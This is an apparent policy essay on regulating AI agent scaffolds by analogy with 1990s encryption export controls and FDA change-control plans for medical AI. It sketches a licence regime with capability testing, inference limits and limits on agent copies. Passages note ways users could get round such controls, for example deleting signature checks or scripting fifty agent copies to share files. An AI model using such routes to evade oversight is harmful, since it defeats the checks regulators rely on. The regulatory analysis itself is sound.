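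The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in January 1996 with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tried 830,000 keys a second.

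At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,750 years. But in July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine cost about three times as much as the student's computer, but its special-purpose chips tried keys roughly 100,000 times as fast. The government raised the general limit for mass-market software to 56 bits at the end of that year, so the new limit was already out of date when it took effect.

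Inspectors could still measure key length perfectly, but the protection a given length provided had changed. A cap on training compute has a similar weakness, since better algorithms and scaffolds change what a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do.

### PGP, and a book that became a munition on disk

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt email with 128-bit keys. It soon reached the internet and spread abroad. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, but prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation left him at risk of prison for years and did not remove the copies already in circulation.

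The engineer Philip Karn tested the rules more deliberately. On 2 March 1994, the State Department ruled that the book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs, was outside its control (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1996). A week later, Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code. On appeal, the US State Department (1994) confirmed that the diskette was a "defense article", so exporting it required a licence.

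Government lawyers argued that code on a disk makes encryption easier and more reliable than code on paper does. That is true, but the difference is only the time it takes to type or scan the pages. Karn replied that the explanations in the book, which could be exported freely, were more useful than the code. The court ruled for the government in March 1996. The following year, PGP's makers legally exported their source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the working software.

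### Code as protected speech

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and discuss it with other scientists. He argued that requiring a licence violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In December 1996, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

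By then President Clinton had ordered control of commercial encryption exports transferred from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new regulations tried to avoid the speech problem by distinguishing what code does from what it communicates. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000) kept this distinction, stating that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. The Commerce Department generally exempted publicly available software from export control, but it exempted encryption software only if it was printed in a book.

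Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again in 1997. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000, another appeals court ruled for Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that regulation of what code does is allowed if the government's interest is strong enough. It sent the case back to the lower court.

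The Supreme Court never settled the question. A law requiring a licence to publish scaffolds would therefore face a serious challenge in the United States, though the government could still win. The challenge might be stronger than Bernstein's, because much of a scaffold can be plain English. For example, a person and a model can both follow the same page of instructions for checking a program for flaws. The government could more easily defend limits on running a system, or on selling access to it, than limits on publishing the text.

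### The liberalisation of 2000

In January 2000, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to private customers almost everywhere after a technical review. Sales to most foreign governments still needed a licence, except for retail products. Anyone could post free source code online after emailing the bureau the code's web address. In October, the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies ship most products to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they filed for review. A main reason was that the European Union had relaxed its own rules, and American companies would otherwise have lost business.

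The government still banned exports to a few embargoed countries. Otherwise, it had largely stopped trying to limit the strength of encryption in commercial products and settled for knowing what companies were selling.

### Products with a hole for encryption

Large programs consist of parts that connect through interfaces. An email program with a cryptographic interface can send a message to a separate module, which encrypts the message and returns it. A company can sell the program without the module, which developers called "crypto with a hole", and let customers choose their own.

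A program with an empty socket for an encryption module cannot encrypt anything, and the munitions list did not mention such programs. The State Department and the NSA controlled them anyway, because they considered the ability to encrypt latent in the product, and generally refused export licences. According to the National Research Council, the concern was that if American companies sold programs with a common socket around the world, a foreign company could offer a strong module that fitted all of them. Officials controlled the programs because American law could not reach the foreign module.

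The control had a somewhat clearer legal basis after the transfer to the Commerce Department. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, notes that the department's list included software "specially designed or modified" for use with encryption software. A program written to call a standard encryption interface would presumably fit that description, even if it contained no encryption code.

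Sockets, which let a program accept add-on modules, were hard to control because programmers use them for many purposes. Microsoft's OLE technology, for example, could accept a module that encrypted files or one that compressed them. The National Research Council thought the government might be able to stop the spread of sockets made for encryption but would struggle to stop general-purpose ones. Companies also worried about connections that customers were never meant to see. One told the council it avoided building its product in separate parts because a skilled user might find the internal boundary and swap in a stronger encryption module.

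Microsoft found a way to export Windows with a socket. In June 1995, the government moved Windows NT to the more lenient list on the following terms:

1. Windows came with a module that used 40-bit keys.
2. Other companies could write modules, but Windows would run only those with Microsoft's digital signature, a code that shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since.
3. Microsoft signed a module only if its maker certified that it would follow the export rules.

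Microsoft told developers that an open interface would have made Windows itself ineligible for export. Requiring Microsoft's signature on encryption modules moved the burden of compliance from hundreds of application companies to the few that made the modules. The National Research Council thought this could work if users could not easily bypass the signature check and Microsoft kept its signing key safe.

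The Bureau of Export Administration's January 2000 rules finally defined an "open" interface as one designed so that a customer or someone else could add encryption without the manufacturer's help. An interface that required the manufacturer's signature counted as closed. The definition also excluded general interfaces such as OLE, which could accept either encryption or something else.

The control on open interfaces outlived most of the others. In October 2000, the bureau lifted the licence requirement on products with these interfaces for the same European and allied countries, but kept it elsewhere, except for American companies' own subsidiaries. *When a license is required*, from the bureau's successor, BIS, still lists these products as needing a licence for every customer outside a group of favoured countries. An American company can therefore sell finished products with strong encryption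 to private customers in most of the world, but needs a licence to sell some of those customers a product that lets them add their own encryption. The rule presumably remains to keep customers from adding encryption that American officials have not reviewed.

### A socket for a model

A similar rule for AI might cover any software that lets a customer insert a model without the manufacturer's help. Most scaffolds, including OpenClaw, would fit that description. The exemption for general interfaces would then be hard to apply, because a scaffold usually reaches its model through an ordinary web request, the same kind a program might send to a weather service. Nearly every scaffold would be exempt if lawyers looked only at that connection, but covered if they looked at the whole program, which is useless without a model.

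Signature checks would not work well for agent scaffolds either. Microsoft could enforce its check because it sold Windows as compiled code that few customers could alter. Many scaffolds are short, readable scripts, so a user could delete the check or ask a coding agent to write a new loop without it.

The encryption rule was also based on the assumption that the module was the dangerous part. The socket only made a strong module more convenient and gave it a huge number of users. Under a cap on training, the module is a permitted model, and the concern is what the surrounding software adds to it. Checking what goes into the socket, as Microsoft did, would not prevent someone from putting a lawful model in a dangerous scaffold.

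### The control on intrusion software

A later export control came closer to the scaffolds that security researchers use. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added a category called intrusion software. The term meant software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. Governments mainly wanted to restrict the sale of surveillance tools to repressive regimes.

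The controls applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. The drafters tried to regulate the system around an exploit without controlling the exploit.

In May 2015, the Commerce Department proposed to require a licence for exporting these products and technology to every country except Canada. Security researchers objected that the definition described much of their ordinary work. Researchers often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, then explain to the software's maker how it works. If the maker was abroad, that explanation could require a licence. A company with staff in several countries might need one to discuss a flaw internally, and Google said it could need thousands. After more than 260 public comments, most of them critical, the department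 dropped the proposal and the United States sought to renegotiate with its partners.

The 2017 revision exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. It also narrowed the control on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The Commerce Department issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. It allows most exports without a licence but still restricts sales to certain governments and exports that the seller knows, or has reason to know, will be used to break into systems without permission.

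The first definition took more than eight years to become a working American rule, which added exemptions based on purpose to a definition based on technical form. A scaffold that a company builds specifically to turn flaws into working attacks might fall under the control on generating intrusion software. A general agent loop would not, even if it does the job just as well, because it wasn't specially designed for that purpose. The United States also exempts published software from most of its export controls, so the rule does little about attack scaffolds that anyone can download.

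### Evidence that the encryption controls failed

The controls did not stop people from copying encryption software abroad. PGP is the best-known example. By March 1996, a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council estimated that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download such software. A disk with encryption software on it looks like any other disk, and someone abroad with one copy could make any number of others. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the controls futile at best.

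Companies also had legal ways around the export controls. An American company could sell a foreign partner a program's source code without the encryption, and the partner would then add it. A foreign company could also buy an American one along with its encryption products, and the US government generally didn't try to get the products back. China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus shows that a government can be much stricter about acquisitions.

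The controls were least effective against the most important intelligence targets. Major powers developed their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used systems that were practically unbreakable.

### Evidence that they worked for a time

The controls did delay strong encryption in the products most people used. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and a government study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Separate encryption programs were available, but they were less convenient, and many were poor, including a British product that accepted a single-character password.

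The export controls also affected software users in the United States. Netscape offered its web browser as a free download with weak encryption and as a boxed product with strong encryption. Americans could legally buy the strong version, but far more of them used the download. Other companies removed features to avoid the export rules. One removed all the cryptography from a product, including the parts that only checked users' identities, even though it could probably have exported those parts easily.

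Microsoft called the restrictions "a very effective deterrent" to strong encryption in mass-market software. Microsoft had reason to stress the harm because it wanted to sell abroad more freely. But the FBI, which favoured controls, also told the National Research Council that they may well have slowed the spread of encryption in the United States. The effect is more believable because both sides reported it.

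The size of the controls' effect is harder to determine. Few Americans used encryption even though they were free to, so lack of interest must explain part of the delay. The council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial" effect, probably combined with that lack of interest. For mass-market software, the delay lasted at most from the early 1990s until 2000.

The controls also harmed security in the long term. Many web servers kept accepting the weak export-grade encryption long after they needed to. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force some modern browsers and servers to fall back on it, then break the encryption.

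### How far the comparison holds

Scaffolds are at least as easy to copy as encryption software, and easier to write. A good encryption program requires rare expertise because small mistakes can make it worthless, whereas a mediocre scaffold still works and an automated search can improve it.

The kind of success that the encryption controls had would also be less useful for enforcing a red line on AI capabilities. Intelligence agencies benefited whenever ordinary people and companies left their messages unprotected, so a rule that affected only the default settings of popular products was still valuable to them. A red line is meant to stop even one group from reaching a dangerous capability. A determined group would build its own tools, as some governments wrote their own encryption, and would not depend on what Anthropic or OpenAI includes in a commercial product. Delaying a capability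 in popular products might still reduce the number of casual attackers, which matters for crimes that many people would commit if they were easy.

Unlike PGP, a scaffold needs a model and inference compute. Anyone with a copy of PGP could run it on an ordinary home computer at almost no cost and without any company's involvement, so the 1990s controls could not restrict its use once it had spread. After a scaffold's code is public, a model's host can still refuse service, and a group that avoids hosts still needs open weights and chips.

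This advantage shrinks as open models catch up with hosted ones. While it lasts, the encryption precedent supports controlling access to models and compute rather than licensing the scaffold's code.

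## United States rules for changing approved medical AI software

An export licence for encryption covered a product in the form that officials had reviewed. Developers revise scaffolds constantly, so a licensing system for scaffolds would also need rules about changes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has worked on a similar problem for years. It authorises one version of a program, and the manufacturer then wants to retrain the model inside it, support new hardware or fix faults. Patients would wait a long time for improvements if FDA reviewed every version, but hospitals would soon be using software that no official had examined if it reviewed only the first.

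### When a change needs a new submission

Many devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. Riskier devices need premarket approval, which usually requires more evidence. A third route, De Novo, is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate.

After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before it makes a major change to the device's intended use or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this test into a series of questions:

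1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the manufacturer probably doesn't need a new submission.
2. Does it only restore the device to the specification that FDA cleared? Again, probably no submission.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the existing safeguards don't control, or require a new safeguard against such harm? If so, a submission is likely necessary.
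4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, a submission is likely necessary.

The manufacturer answers these questions itself and keeps a record that FDA inspectors can demand. Changes that improve the software count as much as changes that make it worse. Passing routine tests does not remove the duty to submit, because that duty depends on what a change *could* do. The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with the last one FDA cleared, not with the previous release, so it can't avoid submitting a large change by splitting it into small steps.

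### Changes that FDA approves in advance

Under these rules, retraining a model to make it much more accurate usually requires a new submission, even if the manufacturer planned the retraining from the start. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review such changes before they happen. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

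Under § 360e–4 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get an unsafe or ineffective device approved by promising to improve it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

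FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) advises that a plan for AI software should have three parts. This guidance is not binding, but a company that does not follow it must satisfy the law in some other way.

The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes and, for each one, whether software or a person will make it, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining to improve performance, adding new sources of the same kind of input, and using the device for a particular group within the original patient population. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

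The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares the new version with both the original device and the latest one. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change, but it may test again if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan.

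The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the manufacturer makes all of them.

A company that departs from its plan generally makes its device illegal to sell, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same title and the same three elements (FDA, 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that this version also explains how FDA reviews plans on each of the three routes to market. An international forum of device regulators has since published its own guidance on plans for software, according to *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Medmarc, 2026).

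### A plan for an intensive-care alarm

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software for intensive-care units reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The device's plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original.

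FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the plan tolerates a loss of 2 percentage points. If L is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the new version's detection rate, the new version passes when

L > 95% − 2%, or 93%,

and when its false-alarm rate is significantly lower. If it detects 94.5% of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, L is about 93.1% and it passes. With the same rate on only 500 emergencies, L is about 92.5% and it fails, because the smaller test leaves too much doubt.

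Comparing each version with the original device prevents a slow decline in the detection rate. If the manufacturer compared each version only with its predecessor, five updates could each lower the rate by 1.5 percentage points, bringing it down to 87.5%.

In a second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model, notices that it can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan did not mention prediction and none of the plan's tests measured it.

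Other examples show how narrow the permitted changes are:

| Hypothetical device | Change within the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software that helps family doctors assess skin lesions | Use on phones and tablets whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
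| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs, even with equal accuracy |

### Performance after approval

PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a vendor's press release, reports that FDA had authorised 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, including a record 295 that year. The total includes devices without change plans, so it is only an upper limit on the number with one.

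Monitoring depends heavily on the manufacturer. FDA expects companies to track safety and performance as they make changes, and it suggests questions for them to answer, such as whether they can return to an earlier version. But one question is whether the company has a risk-based plan to monitor performance in real use and, "if not, why is it not necessary", so a company may be able to justify having no such plan. The guidance is a good model of how to approve changes in advance, but it gives no results from changes that companies have made under their plans, so it is not evidence that the method keeps patients safe.

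### Generative AI and agents

FDA's existing approach suits software that performs a single task. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for public comment on devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks these devices may be harder to regulate because they accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs, perform several subtasks, and can change through their prompts as well as their models. Changing a prompt changes the scaffold, so FDA now faces a version of the problem that a scaffold licence would have to solve.

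According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the discussion paper contains 26 questions, some about agents. One proposal is to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that general approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants FDA to refine it.

Another idea is that a model's developer could give FDA a file about the model to support applications from companies that build devices around it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective. California's SB 1047 took the opposite approach and made the model's developer responsible for what others built.

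None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so FDA has not yet applied a change plan to such a device.

### A draft licence for scaffold changes

A similar licence for agents could cover a named combination of model, scaffold and tools, with a limit on inference per task. As under section 515C, the combination would have to be below every red line before any change. The builder would compare each later version with the one the regulator licensed.

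| Type of change | Examples | What the builder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Security fixes, repairs that restore licensed behaviour, a new screen layout, removal of a tool | Keep a record |
| Allowed after a fixed capability test | New prompts, tools from a listed class, memory that lasts for one project, more inference up to a stated limit | Pass the test, file the results and keep the old version ready |
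| Needs a new licence | A different or retrained model, tools from an unlisted class, memory shared between projects, more agents, removal of a human approval step | Apply and wait for a decision |

Prompts need a test because a small edit can have a large effect, as the *Blow Out* case showed. FDA could also approve an automated scaffold search in advance by fixing which files the search program may edit and testing the scaffold the program finally selects. FDA could not review every candidate, because Meta-Harness can try dozens of scaffolds in a few hours, while FDA authorised 295 AI devices in its busiest year.

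A medical device manufacturer has to show that its product succeeds, so careless testing usually hurts the manufacturer. A careless capability test would instead help a scaffold builder pass, because the builder would have to show that its system fails at dangerous tasks. Independent testers should therefore run the test and try hard to make the system succeed at those tasks.

Proving that a system can't do a task is also expensive. If it fails in all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1%, and a user with a reliable checker and 500 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. To keep that user's chance below 5%, the rate per attempt must be below about 0.01%, and showing this would take roughly 29,000 failed attempts. At $10 each, the average cost in AISI's longer hacking tests, testing a single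 task would cost $290,000. Limiting customers to fewer attempts would reduce this cost, so the licence depends on someone enforcing the inference limit.

### Three changes under the licence

Suppose a company has a licence for a coding agent that runs as a single copy on a hosted model. The agent can edit files and run a project's tests.

The company wants to add a debugger. If its licence lists software-development tools, it can do so once the agent passes the hacking tests with the debugger. Big Sleep uses a debugger to find vulnerabilities, so those tests should include flaws that are hard to find without one. A tool for sending money would belong to an unlisted class and need a new licence.

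This works only while the builder controls which tools the agent has. An agent with a command line and internet access can download a debugger by itself. The original test would then have to allow any software the agent could install, and the list of approved tools would no longer restrict much.

The company wants to give the agent persistent memory so that it can keep notes from one job to the next. FDA addresses a partly similar case, devices that keep learning after release, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on automatic updates. A memory file raises the same difficulty without any training, because the company ships one version but a month later every customer has a different agent, each with its own notes.

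Testers would need to fill the agent's memory with notes from long work on related problems before running the dangerous tasks, because a test with an empty memory would measure only how the agent performs when it starts work. The draft licence allows this route for memory that the scaffold deletes after each project. It should also limit project length, because one project can last for weeks, as the compiler project did. Notes that persist across projects would need a new licence, with limits on their size, age and sharing between customers.

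Moving from one agent to fifty should require a new licence, even if the company changes only one number in a settings file. If one agent succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, at least one of fifty independent agents will succeed about 39% of the time. Fifty agents working together could also finish long projects much sooner.

The regulator would have to test the whole team on long projects. Thirty runs the size of the compiler project would cost about $600,000. A customer could also avoid the new licence by running fifty copies of the single agent and writing a short script to share files between them. The limit on copies therefore has to apply to whoever runs the agents, and the model's host is best placed to enforce it.

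### Where the medical model stops fitting

The FDA's system relies on a manufacturer that inspectors can visit and courts can order to stop selling. Many scaffolds have no such manufacturer. For example, users have made tens of thousands of copies of OpenClaw to modify. Any of those copies could become a different product, and the original programmer could not take responsibility for all of them.

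Even a commercial builder may not control the whole product. If the host replaces the model, the builder's test results no longer apply. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists limited visibility into other companies' models among the risks in FDA's discussion paper. A scaffold licence would have to require hosts to announce model changes and keep the old version available while builders repeat their tests.

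Medical devices and general agents differ most in intended use. An FDA plan can be short because the device has one medical purpose, and everything else is outside the plan. People buy a general agent for purposes its builder never considered, so the regulator could only list forbidden abilities and test for them. RAPS reports that uncertainty over the limits of intended use is already a concern for generative medical devices.

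In the intensive-care example, the alarm software unexpectedly learns to predict emergencies, and the manufacturer needs a new submission because it wants to sell that ability. An agent that unexpectedly learned to write exploits would be dangerous even if its builder never advertised the ability. The licence should therefore require builders to report any listed ability as soon as they discover it, and to withdraw the change that produced it.

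Misuse of an agent would often be discovered late, because someone who uses one to attack a company has every reason to hide the result. A hospital, by contrast, can compare an alarm with what happened to the patient. The fixed test would therefore have to catch many of the problems that follow-up can catch in medicine.

### Builders for whom a licence could work

The licence would best fit companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because they control which versions customers use and can afford large tests. California's SB 53 already requires such companies to explain when they consider a frontier model "substantially modified". A published plan listing these types of change would give that phrase a testable meaning for scaffolds as well as weights.

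This approach could also work for companies that sell an agent for one job, such as checking budget requests, on a hosted model. Their tools and tasks change slowly, and a narrow purpose makes unusual use easier to spot. To keep costs reasonable, the regulator could exempt agents with few permissions and small inference limits. Large orchestration services are a harder case because they offer agents for almost any job, but they have known owners and could pay for tests.

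Organisations that build scaffolds for their own staff may need different rules. Medicine has a comparable dispute over AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate system for these models, because he thinks they should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. For scaffolds, a regulator could license the organisation's testing process and inspect its records, without approving each internal tool.

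A licence would do little to control hobbyists, open-source projects or anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips. Most of them could not pay for the tests, and a regulator would often not know that they had changed anything. Requiring a licence would mainly burden those who complied.
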